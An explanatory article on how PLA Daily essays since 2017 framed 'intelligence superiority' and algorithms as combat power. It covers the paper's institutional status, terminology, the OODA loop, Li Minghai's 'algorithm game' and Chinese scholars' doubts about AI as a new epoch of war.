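# PLA Daily on intelligence superiority and algorithms as combat power

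## PLA Daily and the terms of the debate

In Chinese military theory, intelligence superiority (制智权, *zhizhiquan*) means control of the contest in machine and human thinking, so that one's own side judges and decides better and the enemy is prevented from doing so. Since 2017, officers and military academics writing in PLA Daily (解放军报), the newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, have argued that future wars will depend on it, much as earlier wars depended on control of the air or of information. Some of them add that algorithms, data and computing power are themselves combat power (战斗力), the standard Chinese military term for a force's ability to fight and win.

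Foreign analysts of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) rely heavily on PLA Daily articles. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan 2021), written for the American research organisation CNA, surveys 52 Chinese articles on artificial intelligence (AI) in war, 69 percent of them from PLA Daily. The articles' value as evidence depends on what sort of newspaper PLA Daily is.

### The newspaper and its forum page

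PLA Daily, first published on 1 January 1956, is the organ of the Central Military Commission, the body under Xi Jinping that commands the armed forces. According to *People’s Liberation Army Daily* (2026), a profile in State Media Monitor's worldwide survey of state media, the paper belongs to the PLA News Communication Centre, which dates from February 2018. The Centre belongs to the Commission's Political Work Department, which runs Party affairs, ideology and personnel in the military. The staff are soldiers or civilian employees of the military and are promoted through military channels. No outside board or regulator can overrule the military leadership.

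Xi described the paper's purpose bluntly on a visit in December 2015, telling staff that the army's newspaper bears the Party's surname (军报姓党), according to *坚持军报姓党坚持强军为本坚持创新为要*, a report by Cao, Luan and Li (2015) for the state news agency Xinhua. State Media Monitor reports that in 2025 the paper ran more than 2,600 editorials, commentaries and theoretical articles connected with Xi's thinking and the Party's agenda, so an essay about algorithms is a small part of its output.

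Many of the essays on AI appeared on a page called Military Forum (军事论坛). The page of 20 June 2019, for example, has a duty editor's name and an email address at the top, followed by four signed articles by different authors. Its column headings include "Trimming the lamp to look at the sword" (挑灯看剑), a line from a Song dynasty poem, and "Contending views" (观点争鸣). PLA Daily (2018) had already used the second heading in January of that year.

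On the June 2019 page Hu Jian, who had long worked on military exercises, complained that some of the PLA's new theories of operations became distorted as soon as troops tried them in the field. Hu blamed writers who had copied foreign ideas uncritically and produced "academic garbage", and reminded readers that the PLA had never fought a typical mechanized war. Elsewhere on the page Yang Yaohui enthusiastically described a networked fighting force whose "cloud brain" would offer commanders unexpected moves, as the program AlphaGo does in the board game Go. Two weeks later a PLA Daily (2019) contributor called military AI a double-edged sword. These writers disagree about theory and technology, but none of them questions the Party's command of the army.

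### What a signed article counts for

Every Military Forum article has passed an editor who works inside the military's political system. That rules out open dissent and suggests that the leadership does not object to the subject, but it is weak evidence of anything more. Each article is its author's argument, not doctrine, and it does not give orders or allocate money. Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that the ideas in their sample may not represent official policy, though they may show what the wider military community is considering. They found opinions different enough to conclude that the PLA had not yet reached an official understanding of what AI-driven war is.

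*PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, Iida's survey for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), identifies contributors from within the PLA, at the National Defense University, the Army Infantry College and the Academy of Military Sciences. The Academy is the PLA's highest research institute for military science, and its researchers wrote more than a quarter of the articles in the CNA sample. It also helps write doctrine. According to *China military watch*, a column in Australia's The Strategist that summarises a RAND Corporation study, the Party lays down a guiding theory of war, the Central Military Commission derives a military strategy from it, and the Commission and the Academy then develop operational concepts and doctrine. The official military media feed into that work from a lower level. An essay by an Academy researcher may therefore be close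 to something in draft, or it may be one person's enthusiasm, and readers cannot tell which from the byline.

The texts nearest to doctrine in the Western sense are the PLA's operational regulations (作战条令). According to Jamestown Foundation's *The PLA's Forthcoming Fifth-Generation Operational Regulations*, they consist of campaign guidance for large operations and combat regulations for tactics. For other texts, Peter Mattis's *Observations on PLA Studies* offers a rule of thumb it credits to CNA, that authoritative PLA books tend to have chief editors and an editorial committee, and that the relevant departments will have coordinated on the text. His earlier War on the Rocks article, *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?* (2015), gives the standard contrast. Two colonels thinking as individuals wrote the famous *Unrestricted Warfare*, whereas 35 Academy researchers produced *The Science of Military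 Strategy* in coordination with PLA departments. By that test, a forum essay signed by one, two or three people counts as individual opinion, like *Unrestricted Warfare*.

Defence white papers carry more weight because the government issues them in its own name. They are partly publicity. Xinhua's *China Issues White Paper on National Defense in New Era* (2019) says that year's edition was meant to help the international community understand China's defence. But their wording follows policy closely enough that a change in wording can point to a change in policy. Jamestown Foundation's *China’s New Military Strategy* inferred from the language of the 2015 edition that China had changed its strategic guideline, the basic guidance from which the PLA plans for war.

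The official wording on AI has changed slowly. In 2015 the government wrote only that war was evolving faster towards "informationization", meaning war organised around information technology. The State Council Information Office's *China's National Defense in the New Era*, published on 24 July 2019, added that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". NIDS's *China's 2019 National Defense White Paper and Intelligent Warfare* identifies this clause as the new element.

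Reports to the Party congress, which meets every five years, set the direction for the whole state. In the 2017 report, Xi called on the PLA to speed up its adoption of AI. The Strategist's *Xi’s CCP congress speech indicates a major push towards military intelligentisation* observed that the 2022 report was more specific and singled out unmanned, intelligent systems. Both reports endorse the use of AI in war, but neither goes as far as claiming that algorithms decide battles. Iida expected that if the PLA's debate ever reached a consensus, the result would appear in a white paper or a congress report.

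### The sequence of forms of war

Behind the articles lies a theory of history in stages. Wang, Bai and Yuan (2019), in *突出主要内容搞好战争设计*, the article on "war design" that appeared on the page of 20 June, define a "form of war" (战争形态) as a historical stage whose main marker is the technology of its principal weapons. They count four so far:

- cold weapons, such as swords and spears;
- firearms, in Chinese "hot weapons";
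- mechanized war, with its tanks, aircraft and warships;
- informatized war (信息化战争), organised around networks, sensors and precision weapons.

The fifth stage is intelligentized war (智能化战争), organised around AI. Hsieh (2020) lists all five stages in *共軍對智能化戰爭之認知與啟示*, a Taiwanese air force journal article on how the PLA sees the coming change. Li Minghai of the National Defense University, whom Iida cites, counts only four, including intelligentized war, because he ties each form of war to a mode of production and groups firearms and tanks together in the industrial age.

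Wang and colleagues wrote that recent wars mix several generations, but that war as a whole is advancing towards the higher stage of informatized war, with intelligent features increasingly apparent. They did not say that the fifth stage had arrived, and the white paper five weeks later was about as cautious. Wang and colleagues' own test gives a reason for caution, since a new form of war exists only when the equipment, the way forces are organised and the way they fight have all changed in kind, in that order. Equipment matters most, but new weapons alone do not complete the change.

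In March 2018, Ren Zehua and Jing Bing argued in PLA Daily that intelligentized war is the highest form of informatized war. Li Shijiang and two co-authors went further in the same newspaper that July, expecting AI to bring a military revolution comparable to those that followed gunpowder and the steam engine. Iida attributes the split to how capable writers expect AI to become. Those who expect machines soon to match or replace human intelligence see a break with informatized war, while those who expect machines to remain assistants see continuity.

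The case for intelligence superiority depends on whether AI creates a new form of war or only extends informatized war. If each form of war has its own decisive kind of control, a new form calls for a new kind. If AI only extends informatized war, the decisive goal might still be the older one of information superiority (制信息权), the ability to collect, move and use information freely while denying this to the enemy.

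### The "control" terms and their translation

Chinese terms for military control combine 制 (to control), the thing controlled, and 权 (power or right). 制海权 is the ordinary term for command of the sea, and 制空权 is the term for command of the air. Writers can easily coin new terms by changing the middle of the word.

In PLA Daily (2020), Qi Jianguo grouped the kinds of control by era. Control of the sea, air and land governed the mechanized battlefield, and control of information, cognition and intelligence (制智能权) would govern the informatized one. Qi described war as a competition for control. Qi thus placed intelligence superiority within the informatized era, as one of three kinds of control that matter together, rather than treating it as the mark of a new era. Qi's term 制智能权 means the same as the shorter 制智权.

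"Intelligence superiority" is a misleading translation of 制智权 because it suggests better spying. In a military text, "intelligence" normally means information about the enemy and the work of gathering it, for which Chinese has a separate word, 情报. The 智 in 制智权 means intellect or wit, which a general can have as well as a machine. Li and Zhao (2020) use both terms in one sentence of *打造未来作战优势链路*, a Military Forum essay on building a chain of advantages for future operations. They list 情报 alongside surveillance and reconnaissance as a routine function of a command system, then name 制智权 as the key support for winning.

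"Superiority" is also a little weak as a translation of 制. It suggests a lead, while 制 implies that the other side loses its freedom to act. Chinese has a milder term for a lead, 智能优势 (an advantage in intelligence), which Ren and Jing used in 2018. Iida translates that term as "intelligence superiority" too, so the English phrase can mean either a lead or outright control.

### Data, algorithms, computing power and the OODA loop

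Data are recorded facts that a machine can process, such as radar returns, photographs, radio signals and the positions of units. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that turns such input into a result, such as a judgment that the shape in a photograph is a tank. In present-day AI, much of the procedure is learned from examples rather than written by a programmer. Computing power (算力) is the processing capacity available to run algorithms on battlefield data. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering, whom Pollpeter and Kerrigan quote, equates algorithms with intelligence, computing power with speed and data with resources. On the June 2019 page, Yang Yaohui described a network that would share out computing capacity once located in command posts, so that any unit could use it.

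The OODA loop, devised by the American air force officer John Boyd, combines the three in a cycle of observing, orienting (making sense of what one has observed), deciding and acting. Chinese authors also call it the Boyd cycle (博伊德循环), as Jia and Wang (2020) do in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*. The side that completes the loop faster is supposed to hold the initiative, because its opponent keeps reacting to a situation that has already changed. Tang Jiaming made the same point in PLA Daily without using Boyd's terms, writing that the faster side can "strip the enemy of reaction time" (The Strategist's translation).

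Suppose a rocket launcher stops at the edge of a wood, fires, and drives off twelve minutes later. While it is there, a drone photographs it. A program compares the photograph with thousands of others, identifies the launcher and proposes the nearest gun that can reach it. An officer approves, and the gun fires. The photograph is the data, the program is the algorithm, and computing power determines whether the program takes seconds or minutes. If the whole process takes four minutes, the shells hit the launcher, but if it takes twenty, the launcher has already left.

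Besides speed, Li and Zhao want to trap the enemy in an endless loop of observing and orienting, so that it never reaches a decision. The launcher's crew might attempt this by using decoys and false radio signals to keep the program sorting pictures while the launcher leaves. In intelligence superiority, "control" means stalling the enemy's thinking while one's own runs freely. In 2019, Li Minghai called the contest between the opposing algorithms an "algorithm game" (算法博弈).

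Three contributors to PLA Daily (2021) wrote that the OODA loop shrank from about three days in the Gulf War of 1991 to three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. They put it at close to real time in the 2020 fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, where drones both found and struck targets. They name no source for these figures and do not say when they start timing the loop. Finding and hitting one vehicle with a drone is a far smaller job than planning a day of air strikes at a headquarters, so some of the decline may come from timing different tasks.

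## 2017 to 2021: how algorithms came to be called combat power

The Pentagon used the term "algorithmic warfare" in an official title in April 2017, 21 months before Li Minghai wrote of an algorithm game. *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), a memorandum of 26 April from the Deputy Secretary of Defense, created a team to turn the department's huge holdings of data into usable intelligence quickly. Its narrow first task was to supply software that would detect and classify objects in drone video and alert analysts in the campaign against Islamic State, who had large amounts of footage to go through. To do this, the team had to label data, develop or buy algorithms, find the computing power to run them, and fit the results into existing programmes in 90-day sprints. The work plan thus already included data, algorithms and computing power, which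 PLA Daily authors later treated as a set.

*The Pentagon's New Algorithmic-Warfare Team* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2017) described the team's premise that keeping a qualitative edge in war would increasingly require AI. The team was then waiting for Congress to transfer $70 million. In December 2017, *Future wars may depend as much on algorithms as on ammunition* (Davenport, 2017) reported a growing view in the Pentagon that algorithms would count as much as ammunition in measuring American strength. The idea that algorithms are a kind of military strength was therefore common in Washington before it became common in PLA Daily.

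### The Chinese reaction

Kania (2017) found in *Battlefield Singularity* that PLA researchers were following American plans closely, particularly the Third Offset, a Pentagon strategy of using AI, robotics and autonomous systems to stay ahead of rivals. The researchers feared that the PLA would fall a generation behind, as it had with information technology. Several also studied Deep Green, a mid-2000s project in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to build software that would generate courses of action for a commander and predict their outcomes.

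Deep Green is closer than Maven to what Chinese writers later wanted. Maven's software recognises things in pictures, whereas Deep Green was meant to help a commander choose what to do against an opponent. The Chinese term for algorithm warfare (算法战) matches the Pentagon's phrase word for word, but the ambition behind it probably owes more to Deep Green and to the game of Go. After AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the PLA held high-level seminars on the match. Kania quotes a commentary that likened the board to the battlefield and the player to a commander.

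Kania also reports that Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, expected AI to change how armed forces generate combat power. Others warned that AI was not all-powerful, and in late 2017 Kania saw no agreed PLA theory of AI in war.

### Dating the terms

The idea of controlling intelligence circulated before 制智权 became a familiar term. On 1 March 2018 Xinhua published six key phrases for understanding intelligentized operations. The first was 制智为要, "controlling intelligence is the essential thing". *A Smarter Battlefield?*, in China Brief, translates it as "system intelligence is central", which loses the verb "control". In February 2019 Dong Jianmin wrote in China National Defense Daily, a sister paper of PLA Daily, that future wars would be fought to seize dominance in intelligence. Iida reports that in July 2019 Liu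 Haimin and Guo Qiucheng wrote in PLA Daily that they expected the struggle for control to shift from information, the sea and the air to intelligence, space and networks.

This was not yet the standard list. When Xu Yan and Fu Wanjuan listed the kinds of control that mattered in September 2019, they included the information, electromagnetic, cyber and psychological domains but not intelligence, according to Iida's summary.

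The exact term 制智权 had appeared in PLA Daily by 11 February 2020, in the essay by Li and Zhao. They did not explain it, so it was probably already familiar to their readers. On the same page, Zhao Guolin and two co-authors listed "algorithm operations" (算法作战), a longer form of 算法战, among the capabilities that cyber and electronic warfare commands should build, also without explaining the term. A related expression, "winning by algorithms" (算法致胜), had appeared in a technical journal on unmanned systems in 2018, in an article whose lead author worked for a state missile and aerospace company.

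### Li Minghai's algorithm game

Li Minghai set out the theory in two articles at the start of 2019. The Washington Times (2019) dated the one in PLA Daily to 19 January. English-language accounts disagree about where Li worked. Brent Eastwood, writing in China Brief in February, called him an analyst from PLA Daily. Two months later in the same journal, Wang and Dotson (2019), in *The “Algorithm Game” and Its Implications for Chinese War Control*, identified him as a senior colonel who taught at the PLA's National Defense University. He was deputy director of a centre for war and crisis response in the university's National Security College, where Iida also places him. Li therefore wrote for PLA Daily as an outside contributor.

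Iida dates the PLA Daily article to 15 January, as do Wang and Dotson, and Xinhua's website also carried it that day. The second article appeared in issue 2 of the magazine Qianxian (前线), and a website of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences republished it on 22 February.

Li argues that the mechanism of victory changes when war moves from its informatized to its intelligentized form. In informatized war two systems clash, and each side tries to break up the other's network of sensors, headquarters and weapons. In intelligentized war the contest is between algorithms, and superiority in algorithms produces superiority in war. The steps are these:

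1. Sensors collect more data than a staff can process in time. Li blames the fog of war partly on this backlog.
2. Better algorithms clear the backlog, so one side understands the situation sooner.
3. That side forecasts how the battle will develop and works out the best way to fight it.
4. It acts on the forecast before the enemy is ready and, in Li's phrase, prevails "before battle starts".

Li expects quantum computers to speed this up exponentially, producing new plans as fast as the enemy changes its own.

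The evidence is thin. Li's article cites a Russian operation in Syria in late 2015, in which ten unmanned ground vehicles and one drone were said to have killed 70 fighters. Even if the account is accurate, it shows machines replacing soldiers in an assault, not one side predicting better than the other, and the defenders had no comparable algorithms. Eastwood also noted that Li proposes a "cloud brain" linking all units but gives no concrete steps for building one.

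Li's term "algorithm game" suggests a deeper difficulty with step 3. Wang and Dotson trace the term to algorithmic game theory, a field that combines computer science with the mathematics of strategic choice. In a game, each player's best move depends on what the other does, and a player may gain by being unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can cross a river at either of two bridges and decides by tossing a coin. No algorithm can predict the toss correctly more than half the time. Real attackers give themselves away because they have to move fuel, vehicles and bridging equipment, and a good algorithm might detect these signs first. But then the advantage comes from detecting preparations, and an enemy who knows this can fake them at the other bridge. Algorithms can therefore improve the odds in such a contest, but they cannot make victory certain before it begins.

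### Controlling escalation

Wang and Dotson connected Li's promise of prediction with an older Chinese idea called war control (战争控制). The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, they explain, defines this as the ability to regulate the intensity and scope of fighting so that a war serves the state's policy. It sets four limits. A conflict must not:

- escalate until it threatens the survival of the state;
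- set off crises at home and abroad at the same time;
- do fundamental damage to the economy;
- prevent the country from reaching its strategic goals for development.

As Wang and Dotson read the theory, a state can safely increase violence within those limits to get what it wants, if it does so precisely. Commanders would have to control their own forces and restrict the enemy's choices by attacking its weapons and information systems. They would also have to know in advance how the enemy would respond to each step. Wang and Dotson thought this was beyond human ability. If Li's algorithms can forecast the enemy's reactions, a commander could raise or lower the violence with some confidence about the result.

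The connection is their inference. As far as they knew, no official PLA doctrine contained Li's ideas in April 2019, but they took Li's post and his publication in official outlets as signs that the ideas were developing among people close to doctrine. They did not know whether AI could support decisions in the confusion of real combat, or whether officers would hand decisions over to it.

The theory also assumes that an adversary will recognise a limited attack as limited. A government under attack may be unable to tell a limited strike from the start of a larger one, especially if the strike has disabled the systems the government would use to find out. A later article from NDU Press (2023), the publisher of the American National Defense University, raised the concern that little research existed on how the United States would interpret the PLA's introduction of AI. An algorithm trained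 on past American behaviour would have few examples of American reactions to PLA AI to learn from.

### From data to combat power

Li Minghai described a contest between algorithms but said little about what a force should build. Li and Zhao's February 2020 essay is more practical. They first call for a change in how joint forces generate combat power, the same formula Liu Guozhi had used, then assign data, computing power and algorithms to successive stages of the OODA loop, with intelligence superiority supporting the whole loop.

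Observation depends on data. Li and Zhao write that informatized war has the "human in the loop", because how much a force can handle depends on its people's intelligence and the capacity of their information systems. Intelligentized war, in their account, has "data in the loop", and the first struggle is for control of data. They use "human in the loop" to describe who sorts the information, whereas in Western debates it usually means that a person must approve an attack. They want machines to clean data, search it and recognise patterns, with people assisting. At present people do most of this, with machines assisting. The data would come from satellites, drones, underwater sensors, electronic surveillance and navigation systems, and would all be placed on a common record of time and position.

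An enemy can attack this stage without hacking a computer by hiding, jamming the sensors or showing them decoys. The PLA Daily (2021) article that gave the OODA times predicted that "data-decoy warfare" would develop for this purpose, and PLA Daily (2020) had already warned that algorithms remain vulnerable to poisoned data. If the rocket launcher at the edge of the wood has three inflatable copies nearby, more photographs may only produce more false sightings.

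Computing power serves orientation. Li and Zhao propose a system of cloud storage, cloud computing and "cloud intelligence" that would connect isolated reports, interpret images, text and sound, and forecast events. In the case of the launcher, the system might match a photograph with a radio signal and a radar track of the shells it fired, and conclude within seconds that all three belong to the same vehicle.

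A cloud brain is vulnerable because it depends on a few large installations and the links to them. An enemy could bomb a data centre, cut its power, jam its connection to units in the field, or flood the system with plausible signals that delay the useful ones. Iida reports that Li Minghai expected a cloud brain to reconfigure itself after a cyberattack and keep making decisions. That would help if some nodes failed, but a unit with no connection would still have to rely on the computer it carried.

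Li and Zhao make their strongest claim for algorithms when they discuss decision-making. They write that planning and decision are the key to raising "new-quality combat power" (新质战斗力), and that intelligent algorithms must form the core. They want the software to examine all the data on an operation and its targets, including relationships too loose for ordinary rules. It would start from assumptions about strategy and where to place forces, then search battlefield data for causal links that logical reasoning could not reach. Finally, it would train on known inputs and outcomes, in the manner of a neural network or biological evolution, until it could handle a complicated battle.

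Training is the hard part. AlphaGo could learn from an enormous number of games because the rules of Go are fixed and every game has a clear result. The PLA has little recent combat experience, and Kania thought the PLA might struggle to collect suitable data on its own forces and its likely opponents. Simulated battles can fill the gap, but the software then learns the assumptions of whoever designed the simulation. Patterns in data also do not establish causes. If an enemy brigade has always moved its field kitchens two days before an attack, an algorithm may learn to predict an attack whenever the kitchens move, and the enemy can deceive it by moving them when no attack is planned. The 2021 contributors had a name for attacks on this part of the chain too, "algorithm-countering warfare" (算法制衡战).

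Li and Zhao add weapons control as a fourth advantage, since a decision has no effect until a weapon carries it out. Data centres and supercomputers would send routes and strike plans to weapons before launch or during flight, and image recognition would correct the weapons' aim as they approached a moving target. The essay does not discuss who would authorise the strike. Hao Fei and two co-authors addressed this in PLA Daily on 18 March 2021, writing that people must decide whether, when and how to carry out a strategic precision strike, after which AI could help to run it.

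Li and Zhao describe algorithms as a source of combat power that still needs sensors and weapons to have any effect. Huang Yusen went further on the same March 2021 page, writing that the core of intelligentized war is intellect (智), that its leading force is computation (算), and that intelligence will carry more weight than firepower, mobility or information.

### Did algorithms shorten the loop?

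If computation is becoming the leading force in war, recent wars should show some sign of it. The most concrete figures in these PLA Daily articles are the OODA times that Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu published on 18 May 2021.

| War | Time for one loop | Reduction since the previous war |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | about 3 days | |
| Kosovo, 1999 | about 3 hours | 24-fold |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes | about 9-fold |
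| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes | about 2-fold |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | near real time | no figure |

From 1991 to 2003 the loop fell from 4,320 minutes to 10, about a decade before deep learning made computers good at recognising images. In those years American forces gained the tools of informatized war: better communications, satellite-guided bombs, drones that sent back live video, and aircraft that waited overhead for a target.

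The last entry does not support the case for algorithms. A drone that both finds and strikes targets saves time because nobody has to pass the target to another unit. Its operator can see a vehicle on a screen and fire at it without software that analyzes the battle. American forces were already using armed Predator drones this way in Afghanistan in 2001, so the difference between 19 minutes for that war and near real time for 2020 may be due more to the choice of examples than to two decades of progress.

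The three authors' article warns of new dangers in intelligentized war. They use the figures to argue that opportunities to strike will be brief, not to prove that algorithms win wars. They expect this because of broader surveillance, faster planning, better cooperation between services, and fast, precise weapons. Hao and colleagues likewise expected hypersonic missiles to shorten the time between firing and impact, an improvement that comes from engines and airframes.

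A short loop may also achieve little if a force can't find targets. Elsewhere on the May 2021 page, Lu Feng and Liu Zhichao write that Yugoslav forces hid among mountains and forests in 1999 and kept more than 80 percent of their fighting strength through 78 days of NATO bombing. By the same page's count, NATO's loop had shortened to three hours by then.

How much time an algorithm could save depends on which steps take up the remaining minutes. Suppose that in a ten-minute loop, identifying the target takes three minutes, deciding takes two and the weapon takes five to arrive. Software that identified the target instantly would still leave seven minutes. A faster missile or a closer gun might save more. This fits the view of Jia and Wang, who expect AI to speed up the loop and produce a more capable version of informatized war.

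The case for algorithms is stronger when there are many targets at once. One analyst watching one drone can help complete a very fast loop, but a thousand drones would need a thousand analysts, or software like the kind Project Maven set out to build. The figures for 1991 to 2020 show only how long a single loop took, not how many a force could run at once.

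## 2020 to 2025: doubts inside the paper and readings from outside

Three months after Li and Zhao explained how algorithms would produce combat power, PLA Daily's Military Forum page carried a short article by Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei, "Controlling the risks of intelligentization" (管控好智能化风险, 7 May 2020). They name five risks: competition, reliability, autonomy, diversification and proliferation. Despite the title, they propose no measures to control any of them. They accept that AI can bring a strategic advantage, but the risks they describe undercut several assumptions behind the case for intelligence superiority.

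### Five risks and what they undercut

Xu and Yang think the technology is still too weak for anyone to guarantee that it will behave robustly and predictably, but that armed forces will adopt it anyway because no great power dares to fall behind. They call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side chooses sensibly for itself and both end up worse off. For example, two states might each have the choice of fielding a targeting program now or spending two years testing it. Fielding it now gives a state a lead if its rival waits, and keeps it from falling behind if its rival doesn't. Both therefore field untested programs, which leaves neither ahead and makes their weapons less reliable. Advocates of intelligence superiority, by contrast, assume that the faster side ends up in control.

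Li Minghai's theory also assumes that better algorithms give a truer picture of the battle. Xu and Yang point out that enemies routinely break into and sabotage each other's systems, and that algorithms built on big data are still vulnerable to poisoned data. They add that even without sabotage, when several parties deploy AI on one battlefield, the systems complicate the environment for one another, and errors and accidents become more likely.

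Xu and Yang depart furthest from the usual argument when they discuss speed. They imagine a fully automated battlefield where AI quickly locks on to targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers and designs the strikes. In the standard account of the OODA loop, this speed gives the faster side the initiative, but an opponent who can foresee the strikes has a reason to shoot first. Xu and Yang conclude that shorter decision times make pre-emption more tempting, and that a misjudgment by an automated system at the strategic level could be devastating. Faster strikes also leave a government less time to judge whether an attack is limited, which makes the controlled escalation that Wang and Dotson discussed even harder.

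Finally, "control" implies that one side can deny something to the other. AI is largely software, and civilian firms keep improving it, so Xu and Yang expect states to have great trouble tracking or restricting it. They compare its spread over global networks to scattering radioactive material around the world. Cheap unmanned weapons also reduce the casualties and cost of fighting, which lowers the threshold for starting a war. The other side may treat an unmanned submarine on reconnaissance as one preparing to attack, because the two look much alike.

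Pollpeter and Kerrigan found similar worries in their sample of articles from 2017 to 2020. Some writers expected AI to encourage first strikes, and some thought cheap robots would make war more likely by letting weak countries fight strong ones on more equal terms. Pollpeter and Kerrigan suggest that Chinese writers may also see this as an opportunity, since it could help the PLA defeat the United States.

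### Keeping people in charge

PLA Daily usually answers that people will remain in command. In an article about the infantry of the future, printed on the same page as Xu and Yang's, Li Jiyong wrote that the human role becomes more prominent as technology advances. In Li's account, soldiers fight beside robots and plan with software, but must still be ready to use the bayonet.

Most writers in the CNA sample agreed, at least about strategy, though they expected people to have only limited control over machines in tactical fighting. Pollpeter and Kerrigan attribute this partly to Marxist and Maoist teaching that people are the decisive factor in war. The writers argued that people design and manage the machines, that the aim of war is to influence a human enemy, and that machines lack human ingenuity. A minority expected machines to replace people completely because war would become too fast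 and complex.

The majority do not answer Xu and Yang's point about time. An officer who helped design a weapon may still have no chance to stop a particular strike. If the officer's approval takes one minute of a four-minute loop, an enemy who skips approval gains that minute. Authors who promise both maximum speed and human control have to give up some of one to get the other.

Elsewhere on the May 2020 page, Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang challenged the idea that computers can forecast battles. They were writing about computer war games, not AI, but their objection applies to the forecasting step in Li Minghai's theory. They say that better data and models can fix some forecasting errors, but nobody can remove those caused by the high randomness of combat. Its possible outcomes vary so widely that one simulated battle, or even the average of many, may be far from what happens. Hu and Wang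 would use simulations to learn how a battle works and find weaknesses in a plan. Computers would calculate routine matters such as movement and energy consumption, while people would make command decisions and judge damage.

Better algorithms could still estimate the range of outcomes more accurately, and it is useful for a commander to know that a plan fails in four runs out of ten.

### An enabler, not a new epoch

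Later in 2020, two civilian scholars, Jia Zifang of China Foreign Affairs University and Wang Dong of Peking University, made the fullest Chinese case against the idea of a new epoch. They described AI as an "enabler" (赋能器) that improves the units, structure and process of informatized war without replacing it.

They begin by describing a neural network as a system that sorts data by finding correlations and excels at tasks with clear rules and easily measured results. They criticise a 2016 article in the newspaper *Guangming Daily* that cited AlphaGo's success as evidence that computers could imitate intuition and inspiration. They say one famous case cannot support a forecast about war.

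Jia and Wang think that AI mainly saves time for individual units. The American F-22 fighter entered service about 15 years after its prototype first flew, and a qualified fighter pilot needs about five years of training, at a cost of $3 million to $11 million. A force cannot replace either during a short war, but it can copy a trained program at once. They cite ALPHA, an American program that beat experienced pilots in simulated air combat in 2016 and could run on a $35 computer, and a 2020 American trial in which an AI system beat an air force pilot 5–0. Both contests took place in simulators, and a copied program still needs an aircraft, an engine and weapons, as Jia and Wang acknowledge.

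A force can field more units if each one is cheaper. Jia and Wang invoke Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat in which a force's strength equals the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. Twenty aircraft of quality 1 have a strength of 1 × 20², or 400. Sixty drones a fifth as good have a strength of 0.2 × 60², or 720. Strength grows quadratically with numbers, not exponentially as Jia and Wang say, so doubling the number of drones quadruples it. The model assumes that every drone can find and attack any enemy unit, so the advantage depends on sensors and communications.

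Large numbers of drones also change the structure of a force. An informatized force relies on key nodes such as headquarters, air bases, radar aircraft and carriers, and an enemy can cripple it by destroying enough of them. A swarm can spread sensing, computing and attack across many drones and keep working after losing some. During combat, AI speeds up the OODA loop, especially the decision stage, which Jia and Wang consider the slowest in a modern fighter.

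Jia and Wang nevertheless reject the idea of a new era. First, AI is one branch of information technology, whereas gunpowder, machinery and the computer each opened a whole field. Second, physics limits what drone swarms can replace. Small drones lack the range to make carriers and airfields unnecessary, and they cannot generate as much power as a large ground radar. The most important nodes therefore remain, but face more effective weapons. Jia and Wang call the result "informatized plus specialised intelligence".

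The physical argument has held up better than the technical one. Large language models now write software, plan long pieces of work and carry them out with little supervision, which goes well beyond sorting data under fixed rules. Jia and Wang allowed for this when they warned that AI might advance in sudden jumps. But more capable software doesn't give a drone more fuel or locate a target that no sensor has detected.

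Jia and Wang also disagree with Xu and Yang about the danger of war. They argue that if China and the United States can each destroy the other's key nodes, both will expect ruinous losses and neither will attack. AI strengthens this mutual threat but barely affects nuclear deterrence, because drones cannot break open hardened silos or find every mobile launcher and submarine.

The nuclear half of the argument is stronger than the conventional half. Jia and Wang define nuclear deterrence as stable when each side can retaliate after a first strike. Airfields and headquarters may not survive a first strike, and Jia and Wang expect swarms to offer only a limited ability to strike back, some time in the future. Until then, the side that strikes first may suffer much less, which creates the pressure to strike first that Xu and Yang feared.

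### Replacing or extending information superiority

If Jia and Wang are right, intelligence superiority is a newer part of the struggle for information superiority. Dahm (2020), in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, reached a similar view from PLA sources. He describes a strategy of paralysing the enemy's information networks and then destroying the separated forces with long-range weapons. AI would help choose which parts of the enemy's network to attack and how to protect one's own. The goal of pitting a faster, better-informed force against a paralysed one is older than the interest in AI.

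Dahm also relies on the Chinese text of the 2019 white paper. He says it describes an evolution within informatized war, whereas the official English version describes an evolution towards it. The Chinese does not support this distinction, since 向信息化战争演变 means "evolving towards informatized war". His comparison with an earlier white paper is more useful. In 2002 the government wrote that war was developing towards informatization, and military writers debated the idea for a long time before the PLA had a doctrine. The 2019 sentence about intelligent warfare may have opened a similar debate.

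The next major text was the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*. The PLA National Defense University prepared it, while the Academy of Military Sciences had produced the 2013 edition. In the China Aerospace Studies Institute's translation series, *In Their Own Words*, American air force researchers describe the 2020 book as a capstone document on China's current military strategy.

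Mayer (2025), a doctoral student in business administration, goes further in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, reading the book as making intelligentized war the dominant model of future conflict and turning it into doctrine. Later evidence does not fit that reading. Chai and Hsieh (2024), in *The Development and Challenges of China’s Military Intelligentization*, a study from Taiwan's defence research institute, still gave the current military guideline as winning informatized wars and expected it to change to intelligentized wars in the future. Bresnick (2024), in *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), noted that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare.

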